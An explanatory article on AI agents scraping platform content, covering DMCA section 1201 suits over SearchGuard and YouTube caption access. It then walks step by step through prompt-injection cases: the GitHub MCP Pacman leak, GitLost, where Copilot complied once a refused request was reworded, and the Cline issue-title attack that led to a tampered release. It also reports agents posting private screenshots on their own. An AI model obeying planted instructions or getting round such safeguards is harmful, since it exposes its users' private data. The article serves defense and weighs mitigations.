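2. Google copies the post with Reddit's permission, under a partnership announced in February 2024, and shows an excerpt in its search results.
3. SerpApi sends Google automated searches that look like those of ordinary people, and extracts the text from the results page.
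4. Perplexity buys the text and adds it to a database, from which its software takes material for answers.

Reddit compares the scrapers to robbers who can't get into a bank vault and hold up the armored truck instead.

Reddit alleges that in two weeks of July 2025, SerpApi and the other two scraping companies, Oxylabs and AWMProxy, collected almost three billion Google results pages containing Reddit material. Google supplied the figures under subpoena. The complaint's table covers 13 days and adds up to about 3.1 billion pages, 59% of them SerpApi's. Because the table counts results pages rather than Reddit posts, one popular thread could appear on thousands of the pages counted. SerpApi's share is about 5.9 million pages an hour, while the company advertises "more than 100,000" searches an hour. The advertised number may describe what one customer can run, but at a trial Reddit would have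 to show how Google attributed the traffic to each company.

Reddit also set a trap by creating a test post that, it says, only Google's crawler could reach. Within hours, Perplexity's answers included the post's contents. If the post was as isolated as Reddit alleges, this is good evidence that the text came through Google, but it doesn't show who took it from Google. Reddit points to SerpApi because SerpApi's website listed Perplexity as a customer.

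In May 2024, Reddit told Perplexity to stop using its content commercially, regardless of how Perplexity obtained it. Perplexity's citations of Reddit then rose fortyfold, according to the complaint. That figure comes from an outside analyst who wondered whether the two companies had signed a license. No court has yet tested these allegations against evidence.

### What section 1201 forbids

The section contains three separate bans:

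- **Bypassing an access control**, under 1201(a)(1)(A). This covers anyone who gets around a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work.
- **Supplying tools for bypassing access controls**, under 1201(a)(2). A tool or service is covered if its maker designed it mainly for that purpose, if it has little other commercial use, or if the supplier markets it for bypassing.
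- **Supplying tools for bypassing copy controls**, under 1201(b). A copy control limits what people can do with a work once they have access to it.

Congress did not ban the act of bypassing a copy control, partly so that people with lawful access to a work could still make fair use of it, and this omission matters for YouTube.

A measure controls access to a work if, in its ordinary operation, it requires visitors to use some information or process to reach the work, and the copyright owner has authorized this requirement. A platform therefore has to identify a copyrighted work behind the barrier and show that the work's owner authorized the barrier.

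A plaintiff suing under Section 1201 does not have to prove that anyone infringed the copyright. A House committee compared bypassing an access control to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book, which is an offense whatever the intruder then does with the book. The Ninth Circuit took this view in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), which concerned a program that played World of Warcraft automatically. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a case about garage-door remotes, the Federal Circuit required some connection between the bypass and infringement, but not proof of infringement. *Google's Scraping Suit Highlights Section 1201's Expansive Reach* (Mitchell and Si, 2026) finds similar splits among courts over who may sue, what counts as a protective measure and what counts as circumvention.

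The section appeals to platforms partly because a court can award $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proof of how much the plaintiff lost. If each of SerpApi's alleged results pages from July 2025 counted as one act, the minimum would be about $368 billion. SerpApi's annual revenue is a few million dollars. No plaintiff will collect that much, and a court might count the acts differently, but the threat of such damages can push a small company to settle.

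### Google's suit: whose works does SearchGuard protect?

Both suits concern SearchGuard, which Google introduced in January 2025. When a search comes from a source Google doesn't recognize, SearchGuard sends the browser a short program, called a challenge, that requires the browser to return information about itself and its user. Ordinary browsers do this without the user noticing, but software that sends searches in bulk usually can't, and gets no results. Google alleges that SearchGuard blocked SerpApi at first, but that SerpApi soon found ways to make its searches look as if they came from people.

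On 20 July 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Google's complaint. According to PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026), she found that the complaint described search results as compilations of public information, sometimes with a Knowledge Panel (a box of facts and pictures) that "may contain some copyrighted content". SearchGuard cannot control access to a copyrighted work on a page that has no copyrighted content, so she dismissed that part of the case permanently.

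For pages with a copyrighted picture, Google had not shown that it had the authority to protect the picture. It argued that its licenses to display the pictures implied this permission, but it had not told the court what the licenses' terms were. Gonzalez Rogers dismissed this part too, but allowed Google to try again.

The judge rejected several of SerpApi's other arguments. She ruled that anyone injured by a violation can sue, not only copyright owners, and that Google had adequately alleged that SerpApi bypassed SearchGuard. She also ruled that a measure doesn't have to be aimed only at copyrighted material, according to Search Engine Journal.

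### Reddit's suit: who authorized SearchGuard?

On 31 July Judge Paul Engelmayer let most of Reddit's case against SerpApi and Perplexity proceed. At this stage he had to assume that Reddit's factual allegations were true. SerpApi had argued that search excerpts are too short for copyright protection. Its blog post *Reddit's lawsuit is a dangerous attempt to expand platform power* gave a date, a street address and an incomplete sentence as examples. Engelmayer agreed that names and slogans aren't protected, but found it plausible that at least some of the longer excerpts were creative enough to qualify.

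Users own their posts, which is an obstacle to some platforms' contract claims but matters less under section 1201, because any injured person may sue. Reddit's own staff had also written tens of thousands of posts and comments. Engelmayer found it plausible that Reddit was injured in two other ways: Perplexity had no reason to buy a license from Reddit while SerpApi could supply the same text, and scraping undermined the delete button, which people rely on when they write about addiction or mental health.

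Reddit's license with Google provided the authority that was missing from Google's own complaint. Users grant Reddit rights over their posts in the user agreement. Reddit passes some of these rights to Google in the partnership agreement, which restricts how Google may use the posts and requires it to protect them from unauthorized access. Engelmayer held that the owner only had to authorize protective measures in general, not SearchGuard by name. According to Loeb & Loeb, he distinguished Gonzalez Rogers's decision because Google had only asserted that it had licenses, while Reddit described what its agreements required.

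This part of the ruling is the most open to attack. Somebody who posted about headphones in 2015 had never heard of SearchGuard and probably did not think of the user agreement as permission for Google to block access to anything. Perplexity (2026) argued in its motion that neither Reddit nor its users had any authority over how Google set up or ran the system. But owners routinely leave security to a distributor, as when a film studio requires a streaming service to protect its films without choosing every security measure itself.

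The two decisions compare as follows.

| Issue | Google v. SerpApi, 20 July | Reddit v. SerpApi, 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted work behind SearchGuard | None in ordinary results as Google described them, possible in Knowledge Panels | Plausible for at least some excerpts of posts |
| Owner's authority | Not shown, because Google gave no license terms | Plausible, from the user agreement and the Google license |
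| Who may sue | Anyone injured | Anyone injured, including Reddit |
| Bypassing | Adequately alleged | Adequately alleged against both SerpApi and Perplexity |
| Outcome | All claims dismissed, some permanently | Main claims continue |

Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard controls who can access the text, not what they do with it afterwards. He found two state claims preempted but allowed Reddit's claim that the defendants conspired to bypass SearchGuard to proceed.

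In *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing*, Internet Cases expects the ruling to favor companies whose licenses spell out each partner's duties and its authority to use protective technology. Platforms can easily add such clauses to their next contracts, so the lack of authority that defeated Google's first complaint may be temporary.

### Google tries again

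Google filed a new complaint on 10 August, the last day allowed. Its argument now relied partly on Reddit, which Google said had authorized and requested technical protection of its posts, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026).

SerpApi moved to dismiss again, objecting in *Google tried again. We're moving to dismiss their claims a second time* that Google cited four documents, including a privacy policy, as sources of authority without alleging that any of them mentions SearchGuard, anti-bot technology or automated access. The only specific works Google named were a 1921 photograph of Babe Ruth and a 1951 photograph of Willie Mays, and SerpApi says neither is still under copyright.

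Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the new complaint on 9 November. Schwartz (2026) stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* that she did not rule that SerpApi's scraping is lawful. Google had until 30 November to supply details about its licenses, who owned the copyrights and which content was at stake, or the case would end for good. It is unclear whether Google did so.

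Reddit's license has therefore got Reddit past a motion to dismiss in New York but did not prevent the dismissal of Google's second complaint in California. The results may differ because of how much detail each company gave. But if Google supplies the detail and loses again, the two courts will disagree about the law, and an appeals court may have to decide how specific an owner's permission must be.

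### Can a page be locked if anyone can read it?

SerpApi's main defense is that Google's results are open to anyone with a browser. It argues that it retrieves the same pages a person would see, and that Congress meant the DMCA's ban on circumvention to cover acts such as decryption and getting past a password, according to PPC Land's *SerpApi pushes to kill Reddit's DMCA suit over Google scraping*. Against Google, it also argued that a licensed thumbnail among the results, which it called "a protected pebble on a beach", does not give Google control over the whole page (MediaPost's *Data Scraper Urges Judge To Throw Out Google Lawsuit* (2026)).

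The defense has some support in earlier cases. In *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004), a printer maker argued that a chip in its toner cartridges controlled access to the printer's software. The Sixth Circuit disagreed, because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court reasoned that a lock on the back door of a house does not control access to the house if the front door has no lock.

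Engelmayer answered that SearchGuard does check everyone. It lets people in and keeps programs out, much like a facial-recognition lock that opens for a home's residents. The court in the older Ticketmaster suit, which Goldman recalled in connection with Amazon, similarly treated a CAPTCHA as a probable access control, although any human buyer could pass it.

I find neither comparison exact, a reader may object, because Google's door opens for every human being on earth.

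Unlike a residents' lock, which keeps most people out, SearchGuard excludes only automated reading. Engelmayer's argument still fits the statute's wording better, because the test is whether a visitor needs some process to get in, not how many visitors can complete it.

Section 1201 protects a site only if the site has built something that actually stops a program. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed a claim by the publisher Ziff Davis that OpenAI had violated the section by ignoring robots.txt. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI*, calls it the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. In his *Opinion & Order* (2025), Stein likened the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

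Open-web advocates think the section is the wrong law for these disputes. Techdirt argues that companies have long abused it, that it threatens innovation and that Congress should abolish it. On this view, Reddit's suit turns a rule against bypassing access controls into a general right to decide who may read public pages. Rank trackers and researchers who measure search results use the same methods as Perplexity's supplier, and the statute does not distinguish them by motive. Every three years, the Library of Congress can exempt some acts of bypassing, but not the supply of tools for it.

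Google's critics add that it built its own business by copying websites. DeLaine Prado (2025), in *Why we're taking legal action against SerpApi's unlawful scraping*, replies for Google that SerpApi violates the choices of websites and rights holders about who should have access. Google's common crawlers obey robots.txt, so a site can opt out of Google's search results, and SerpApi offers no equivalent. That is a fair distinction between the two companies, but it does less to justify Google's control over pages whose owners are happy for anyone to copy them. Gonzalez Rogers's permanent dismissal leaves those pages outside section 1201.

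### What a buyer of search results risks

Many agents search the web through a paid service, and their developers may not know how it gets its results. In its first motion to dismiss, Perplexity argued that section 1201 makes nobody liable for merely buying scraped data, and that Reddit relied on a "daisy chain" of steps to connect the company to any wrongdoing (Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026)).

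Engelmayer found it plausible that Perplexity itself had done the bypassing, because it allegedly set the parameters and ran the searches through SerpApi's tool. The ban on bypassing applies to whoever uses such tools, separately from the ban on supplying them, which covers SerpApi. He did not hold that buying scraped data is illegal.

That reasoning could apply to a developer whose agent sends live queries to a similar service. When the agent searches for opinions on headphones, it chooses the search terms, and its request causes the service to query Google at that moment. A company that buys an existing collection of posts is safer under this part of the law because it took no part in any search. The reasoning is even less likely to apply to the person who typed the question, because they chose neither the service nor the search terms.

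The developer can reasonably reply that most customers of a search service never see a challenge or decide how the service handles one, just as a taxi passenger who names a destination does not choose to speed. If Reddit proves only that Perplexity sent ordinary queries, a later ruling could favor Perplexity.

What the developer knew also matters, because a court can reduce or cancel damages for someone who had no reason to believe they were breaking section 1201. Perplexity will struggle to claim this after Reddit's letter. Other SerpApi customers may struggle too, because SerpApi tells them on its website that they needn't care about CAPTCHAs or being blocked by Google. Before connecting an agent to a search service, a developer should ask whether the service has its own index, a license, or neither.

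### YouTube captions without the official API

To find out what a video reviewer thought of the headphones, an agent needs a transcript. YouTube's official API lets a program search for the video and read its description and public comments. According to Google's documentation, however, a program can download a caption track only if the user who authorized it has permission to edit the video, which mostly limits transcripts to the video's creator. Google's developer policies also forbid applications to scrape YouTube, or to download videos without written approval.

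Agent Reach and similar tools instead use yt-dlp, a free program descended from youtube-dl. The agent gives yt-dlp a video's URL, and yt-dlp requests the information that YouTube's own player would need. YouTube returns a list of the available video streams and caption tracks, each with a temporary URL. yt-dlp can then fetch the caption file without downloading the video, and the agent reads the text. YouTube receives only an IP address and a request resembling one from its own player, with no developer key.

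This breaks YouTube's ban on automated access. Whether it also violates section 1201 depends on the barriers between the program and the captions, and YouTube has added several:

- **The rolling cipher**, in use for more than a decade, scrambles part of the address of a video stream. Code in YouTube's player works out the correct value, and YouTube changes the code often.
- **Speed limits**, from 2021, slow a download to a crawl unless the program returns a second value calculated by the player.
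- **Sign-in checks**, common since 2024, ask visitors with suspicious traffic to log in and confirm that they are not bots. Requests from data centers meet them most often.
- **Proof-of-origin tokens**, which spread during 2024 and 2025, are meant to show that a request comes from a genuine YouTube player or app. In 2025 YouTube began to require them for some caption requests.

The first two protect video and sound. The sign-in checks and tokens can also block a program from getting the captions, and they resemble SearchGuard more closely than the first two do.

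### Does YouTube control access or only copying?

Anyone can watch a public YouTube video, so someone who downloads one can argue that the cipher limits copying, not access. If that is right, using a download program does not violate section 1201, because Congress never banned the act of bypassing a copy control. The program's supplier could still be liable under section 1201(b).

The argument first drew wide attention in October 2020, when the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) told GitHub that youtube-dl violated section 1201. GitHub removed the project, then restored it in November after EFF explained that youtube-dl, like a browser, runs the code YouTube sends to every visitor and needs no secret key. This was GitHub's own judgment about the complaint, not a court ruling.

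Yout, a service that lets people save YouTube audio and video, sued the RIAA for a ruling that its service was legal. In 2022 a federal judge in Connecticut dismissed the suit, finding that YouTube's cipher plausibly controls access to the underlying file, which an ordinary viewer cannot reach without extra steps. Yout appealed.

California magistrate judge Virginia DeMarchi reached a similar result in early 2026 in *Cordova v. Huneault*, in which one YouTuber accused another of ripping his videos for use in reaction videos. The defense pointed out that anyone could watch the original videos. DeMarchi let the section 1201 claim go ahead, treating permission to watch a video as different from access to a downloadable file. Like Engelmayer's decision, this was a ruling on a complaint, so it doesn't establish how the cipher works or that the defendant bypassed it.

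Record companies raised the same issue in September 2025, when they accused Suno, the developer of an AI music generator, of ripping songs from YouTube for training. Suno replied that the cipher is at most a copy control.

These cases apply only partly to an agent that reads only captions. If YouTube supplies the caption file without any check, the agent breaks the terms of service but doesn't bypass a technical barrier. An agent that supplies false proof when YouTube requires evidence that the request comes from a real player is in much the same position as SerpApi. A creator who sued could easily show that a copyrighted work was involved, since a scripted review is one. They could also easily show that YouTube had authority to protect their videos if they could point to an agreement allowing it. Using a transcript for a single answer might well be fair use, but courts have generally not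 accepted fair use as a defense to circumvention.

A private user who fetches one transcript is unlikely to be sued, and the sign-in check is a more immediate problem. A user who gets past it by giving yt-dlp their browser's session cookie is giving the program their Google login, which may also give it access to their email and files. According to yt-dlp's documentation, YouTube may ban an account used this way.

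## A public GitHub issue that exposed private repositories

An agent authorized to read a platform can still leak its user's data. Researchers showed this with GitHub's own tools in May 2025 and again in July 2026. Each time, they posted a malicious issue (a bug report or request attached to a repository) where anyone could file one, and an agent that read it copied text from a private repository to a public page. Both teams attacked repositories they had set up themselves, so they exposed no one else's data.

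### The Pacman demonstration

Milanta and Beurer-Kellner (2025), in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, describe the attack that Willison explained with the three conditions for data theft. The two researchers, from the Zurich security company Invariant Labs, used a demo GitHub account. It had a public repository with a simple Pacman game, and several private ones with personal projects and details about the account's supposed owner. They connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official MCP server, whose access covered the public and private repositories alike. The attack then took five steps:

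1. A stranger files an issue on the Pacman repository. It reads like a suggestion for giving the game's author more recognition, and it asks for information from the author's other repositories.
2. The user asks Claude to look at the open issues in the public repository.
3. The agent calls the tool that lists issues, and the hostile one arrives with the rest.
4. The agent reads the private repositories, using the same credential.
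5. The agent opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the code, on the Pacman repository and includes what it found.

Anyone could read the pull request, which included the name of one of the user's private projects, their salary and their plan to move to South America.

The researchers tested only Claude 4 Opus, then days old, in one application and gave no success rate, so the demonstration shows that the leak was possible but not how likely it was. But they described their injection as fairly simple, and they did not need to break into anything.

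### Why there was no bug to fix

The DevClass article *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* describes everything in the attack as "working as designed". GitHub let a stranger file an issue on a public repository, the MCP server returned the issue accurately, and the credential allowed the agent to read private files and open pull requests. GitHub could check that the credential was valid, but it had no way to distinguish a request prompted by the stranger's text from one prompted by the user.

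Milanta and Beurer-Kellner conclude that GitHub could not solve the problem by patching its server, and that any model or application connected to the server was exposed. They are right that there was no faulty line of code to correct. But GitHub could still make the attack harder, and it has since added an option to hide outsiders' posts from agents.

The user could also have stopped the leak by refusing to let the agent read a private repository or open the pull request, since Claude Desktop asks for confirmation before each tool call by default. According to Milanta and Beurer-Kellner, many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even someone who kept the prompts on might have missed the attack. A person who asks for help with open issues expects a pull request, so they would have to read the proposed text to see that anything was wrong.

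### GitLost: the same leak with no user present

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs AI agents automatically, with no user involved in each run. A repository owner describes a task, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation, in ordinary language. GitHub's software turns the description into a CI workflow, an automated job that runs when something happens in the repository. An agent based on a model such as Claude or GitHub Copilot then carries out the task. GitHub released the product as a public preview on 11 June (GitHub, 2026).

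On 6 July, Levi's *GitLost* described how researchers at Noma Security had made such an agent publish a private file. Their test workflow started whenever a person or an automated process assigned an issue. It read the issue's title and text, could reply with a comment, and had read access to the organization's other repositories, public and private.

The hostile issue was written to look like a request from a vice president of sales who had just met a customer. GitHub's automation assigned it, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README files of a public and a private repository and posted both in a public comment. A third repository on the list had no README, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026).

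In the Pacman demonstration, the attacker had to wait for the user to ask about the issues, but here the issue itself triggered the job. *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* reports that Levi traces the leak to a mismatch between permissions and input. The agent had read access across the organization, but anyone able to file a public issue could give it instructions.

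### The protections GitHub had built

GitHub had expected prompt injection. Its *Under the hood* (2026), published four months before GitLost, says the company assumes that an agent will try to read things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has. The agent therefore runs in an isolated container behind a firewall, without access to passwords or tokens. It can only propose changes to GitHub, which are held until it has finished. Separate software then checks that each change is of a kind the owner allowed, limits the number of changes, and removes secrets and other unwanted content.

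These measures address real dangers, including the theft of CI credentials, but they did not prevent the leak. The workflow allowed comments, and one comment was enough to expose the README. A filter for secrets such as passwords would not be expected to remove a README. The firewall did not stop the text because it left through GitHub itself. GitHub also lists a threat scan among its safeguards, but the scan either did not run on Noma's comment or did not recognize the leak.

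The only remaining safeguard was the model's own judgment. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) reports that Copilot refused the hostile request when it stood alone, but complied when the researchers reworded it slightly to read as a continuation of the task already under way. The rewording made the request no safer, so the refusal must have depended heavily on the phrasing.

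The system had no rule limiting where the agent could send private text. GitHub Next, GitHub's experimental projects team, acknowledges this gap in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. At the time of writing, the system tracked data from private repositories but did not stop the agent from sending it to a public place.

### Vulnerability or misconfiguration?

Levi calls GitLost a critical vulnerability, as does SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*. Expert Insights calls the workflow misconfigured.

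The argument for calling this a misconfiguration is that the owner has to take several steps before the attack can work. According to GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations*, a workflow can by default read only its own repository and public ones. To read other private repositories, it needs an additional token, which the owner has to create and supply. The owner can also restrict the agent to a list of repositories. For public repositories, GitHub documents a default filter that shows the agent only text from owners, members and collaborators, or text that a maintainer has approved, so a stranger's unapproved issue would not reach the agent.

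Another default lets only people with write access or higher start a workflow, according to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*. This protection is limited because a trusted person or an automation can start a workflow on an issue that a stranger wrote.

The argument for calling this a vulnerability is that GitHub itself assumes the agent will misbehave, so the product should keep private text out of public comments even when an attacker has fooled the model. Yet if the owner supplies a broad token, the agent can by default read everything that token can access. An owner who wants the agent to answer bug reports from the public also has to relax the filter on authors. A sensible person might do both for ordinary work, and the documentation presents both as supported uses.

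The owner's settings exposed the private repositories, and the product lacked a control that would have prevented the leak. Calling it only a misconfiguration would make owners solely responsible for noticing that two settings, each reasonable on its own, are dangerous together.

GitHub has said little publicly. Noma told the company about the flaw before publishing and proposed a documentation note warning teams about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note and did not respond to questions from the technology site The Register. The Next Web also reported that the flaw had no code fix. No code fix can keep the model from being tricked by planted instructions, but code outside the model can still block the leak.

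GitHub was building such a block. On 12 July, six days after Levi's post, GitHub (2026) merged a code change that lets owners opt out of default limits on moving private data to public places. The limits were already in the specification for the software that enforces them, so the timing doesn't show that GitLost prompted the change. In the product's strict mode, GitHub accepts only exemptions for named servers, not a blanket opt-out.

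### Ten repositories under six rules

Suppose a company has ten repositories. One is public and contains the code for its app, with an issue tracker open to everyone. The other nine are private and include a library the app depends on and the plans for next year's products. An agent handles the public issues, and someone opens an issue asking it to post the plans in a comment. Whether the plans become public depends on which rule the company has chosen.

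| Rule | What happens to the plans | Useful work the company loses |
|---|---|---|
| Token for the public repository only | GitHub refuses to show them to the agent | Tracing a public bug into the private library |
| One repository per session | The agent cannot open them after reading the public issues | Any task that needs two repositories, even two private ones |
| Human approval of every step | They stay private if the person reads the details | Unattended work |
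| Injection detector | They stay private if the detector recognizes the hostile issue | Genuine reports that look like attacks |
| Text from trusted authors only | The agent never sees the request | Reports from the public, unless a maintainer approves each one |
| Data-flow control | The agent may read them but cannot then post publicly by itself | Automatic public replies that draw on private code |

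### Limits on repositories and sessions

Limiting each token to one repository is the most dependable of these rules because GitHub enforces the limit regardless of the model's output. Vijendra Malhotra, a technology executive quoted in InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data*, argues that private repositories kept code safe only while every reader was a human employee. The limit restores some of that protection. The company could run ten agents with a token each, as long as no session holds more than one token. An attacker who controls an agent could still damage the public repository or fill it with spam.

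Much useful work needs more than one repository. GitHub says its Aspire team, which builds tools for distributed applications, uses an agentic workflow to turn finished product changes into proposed documentation in another repository. The company in the example could likewise issue a token that covers only the app and the private library. A hostile issue could then cause the agent to leak the library's code, but not the product plans. Many companies could reasonably accept that risk, provided they do so deliberately.

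Milanta and Beurer-Kellner propose a session limit instead. Software between the agent and its tools records which repository the agent uses first and blocks calls to any other. The company can keep one token for all ten repositories, because a session that begins in the public tracker can't reach the rest. A separate session can work on the private library.

This rule is simple, but it blocks far more than the dangerous combinations. With one public and nine private repositories, the session limit forbids all 45 possible pairs, though only nine include the public repository. Some of the 36 private pairs also need a barrier, for instance if different employees have access to each repository, but most of the work the rule blocks carries no risk of public exposure.

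The limit can also fail if the agent remembers things between sessions. It could save notes about the plans in one session and load them in another, which gets around the limit without opening a second repository. The software must also enforce the limit on every route to GitHub, because an agent that can run shell commands can easily bypass a rule that covers only the MCP server, even by accident.

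### Human approval

Requiring approval preserves the most functionality but relies the most on the employee's attention. If the company's agent handles 20 issues in a morning and asks for approval to open each issue and to post each reply, it makes 40 requests. The attack may add only one more, to read the plans, because the agent can put them in a reply it was going to post anyway. A tired employee has to notice one unusual request among 41, or read the replies closely enough to spot the plans. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, most people approved commands that were much more obviously dangerous.

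Microsoft's *Information-flow control* suggests asking the user about an action only when it would show information to someone who could not already see it, and naming the data and the new readers in the question. An employee is more likely to read such a question if it comes only once a week. But this approach requires the software to track where the data came from.

### Detectors and filters on authors

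An injection detector checks incoming text for attacks. Milanta and Beurer-Kellner report that many off-the-shelf detectors missed theirs. Noma's issue is hard to detect because a sales executive might well ask what a README contains. The request is a problem only because a stranger made it and the answer would be public, and a detector that checks only the text doesn't have either piece of information. GitHub Next calls content filtering a game of cat and mouse, in which attackers keep rewording their instructions while maintainers decide how many genuine posts they are willing to lose.

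Checking outgoing data is more useful when the data has a recognizable form. Since August 2025, GitHub's MCP server has scanned for credentials in tool calls that involve public repositories (GitHub, 2025). The scan could have caught an access key in the Pacman pull request, but it would not have caught a salary or a plan to move abroad, because no pattern distinguishes such private facts from ordinary text.

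GitHub also offers filters based on an item's author instead of its wording. In public repositories, according to GitHub, the MCP server's lockdown mode shows the agent only items whose authors have permission to change the code. In the example, this would stop the attack but also hide nearly every customer bug report, which defeats the purpose of a public tracker. DevClass called an early proposal for such a filter "interesting but crude".

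Agentic Workflows has a finer version with several levels of trust. A code-review agent can be limited to material that maintainers have already merged, while an agent that sorts issues can also read posts from past contributors. Maintainers can approve individual posts from anyone else by adding a label or, if the owner allows it, a thumbs-up. The company's agent could still use customers' reports, but an employee would have to read each one first.

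An attacker who writes a convincing report might get a thumbs-up as well. GitHub Next also warns that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will treat everything posted from it as trusted. Filtering by author reduces the number of people who can attack, but it doesn't limit what happens after an attack succeeds.

### Tracking where data came from

Data-flow control, which researchers usually call information-flow control, assumes that the model may be fooled. Software outside the model attaches two labels to everything the agent reads, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may see the data. Anything the agent writes inherits the strictest labels of its sources. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the destination.

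The rule for readers is an intersection of sets. If R(s) is the set of people allowed to read source s, text based on n sources has the readers

R(text) = R(s₁) ∩ R(s₂) ∩ … ∩ R(sₙ)

The agent may post the text without asking only if everyone who can read the destination is in that set. In the example, everyone can read the issue but only staff can read the plans, so the set contains only staff. People outside the staff can read a public comment, so the software blocks it or asks a person for approval. The wording of the hostile issue doesn't affect the result, because the software compares only who can read each item.

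Microsoft applies this to attacks like Pacman by labeling the public issue untrusted and the private repository's contents private. An agent that has read both may not post publicly. An agent that works only on public or only on private repositories can finish without interruption. In the example, the agent could read a customer's bug report, find the cause in the private library and propose a fix there. It would need approval only to tell the customer.

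*Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes a stricter and simpler version. All tool calls pass through a gateway called SAMOS, where each tool has a label of high or low confidentiality. Once the agent has read a public issue, the gateway blocks it from opening a private repository. This stops the leak one step earlier than Microsoft's rule, but it also blocks the private correction, which would have exposed nothing. A tool that reads both kinds of repository can't be labelled in advance, so Ntousakis suggests having it report which kind it has read, or splitting it in two.

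SAMOS reportedly can block the GitHub attack while preserving the server's normal functions. This result comes from one case study of a known attack, so it is better evidence for the principle than for how the method would perform in daily use. It doesn't show how many harmless tasks SAMOS would interrupt, which a company would want to know before adopting it. The labels also need manual work, and two levels of confidentiality are too few for a company where different teams are allowed to see different information.

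Labels tend to spread, so after the agent opens one private file, everything it writes in that session is labeled private, even a reply that uses nothing from the file. Microsoft's Agent Framework, a kit for building agents, reduces this spread with a second model that has no tools. That model reads the hostile issue, and the main agent receives only the answer to a narrow question, such as which version of the app crashed. If the software accepts only a version number as an answer, an attacker has little room to add instructions.

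The labels can still be wrong. With the experimental feature on, GitHub's MCP server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, including any customer emails or outside code that an employee copied there. Instructions planted in that material would also be labeled trusted.

### A leak with no attacker

Agents can also publish private data without any hostile text. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* that the security company Glow found more than 13,000 internal screenshots, including billing records, in public GitHub repositories. They came from developers at over 300 organizations, who had asked their agents for screenshots of a page before and after a change. Heaton (2026) explains in *Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* that GitHub's command-line program could not attach images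 to a pull request, so the agents created new public repositories and put the screenshots there.

An injection detector would not have caught the leak, because nobody had injected anything. A token without permission to create repositories would have prevented it. Data-flow control would have stopped the screenshots only with a strict rule that compares who can read the data with who can read the destination. A weaker rule that blocks public posts when the agent has read both private and untrusted material would have let them through, because the developers' own work was trusted.

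The software would also have had to detect the upload. The agents worked in a terminal, but the experimental controls in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent cover only selected tools from the GitHub MCP server. Heaton notes that 93% of the leaks were in repositories under employees' personal usernames, which a company would miss if it checked only its own GitHub organization.

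## A GitHub issue title that led to a tampered software release

On 17 February 2026, somebody released a tampered version of Cline, an open-source coding agent, that also installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' computers. The attacker probably got in through the title of a GitHub issue, which an AI agent read while sorting issues. That agent had no permission to publish software, so an attacker who started there had to cross from its automated job into another to publish the release.

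### CI workflows and their secrets

Projects on GitHub use CI (continuous integration) workflows to test, build and release their code. GitHub runs each job in a workflow on a temporary machine, called a runner, which it deletes when the job ends. A job that releases software needs a credential for the registry that distributes it, such as npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. The project's owner saves the credential on GitHub as a secret, and GitHub passes it to the workflows that reference it.

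Cline added an AI issue sorter on 21 December 2025. Whenever anyone opened an issue, a workflow started Anthropic's Claude to analyze it and write a first response. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026), in *Clinejection*, describes how a stranger could get from there to Cline's publishing credentials:

1. The workflow copied the issue's title into Claude's prompt. Anyone with a GitHub account can write a title, so anyone could add instructions.
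2. Claude could run shell commands. If a title persuaded it to install a package that the attacker controlled, the attacker's code would run before Claude could inspect it.
3. The sorter shared a cache with the job that releases Cline's nightly test versions. A cache keeps files, such as downloaded packages, so that later runs can reuse them. The attacker's code could push out the genuine files and leave altered ones in their place.
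4. The nightly job would load the altered files and so run the attacker's code on a runner that held the publishing credentials.

According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the sorter could read the repository and write to issues, but it couldn't change code. The shared cache let it get around those limits.

The nightly credentials could also be used to publish regular Cline releases. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, two stores for code-editor extensions, tie credentials to a publisher, not to a single extension. On npm, Cline published nightly and regular versions under the same package name.

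### Reports without a reply

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. He followed up three times, once with a direct message to Cline's chief executive, but received only a ticket number. He made the flaw public on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

Cline deleted the wrong npm token. Staff then checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but the page did not show the exposed one. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold working credentials for npm and OpenVSX. Khan passed this on to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced everything.

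A week later, someone used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. The program was identical to the previous release, but installing it also installed OpenClaw. StepSecurity, a firm that monitors package releases, flagged the version 14 minutes after it appeared because it came from a user account instead of Cline's usual release workflow. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that the version was downloaded about 4,000 times in the eight hours before Cline withdrew support for it and released a clean one. Automated build systems also download packages, so fewer than 4,000 people may have received it.

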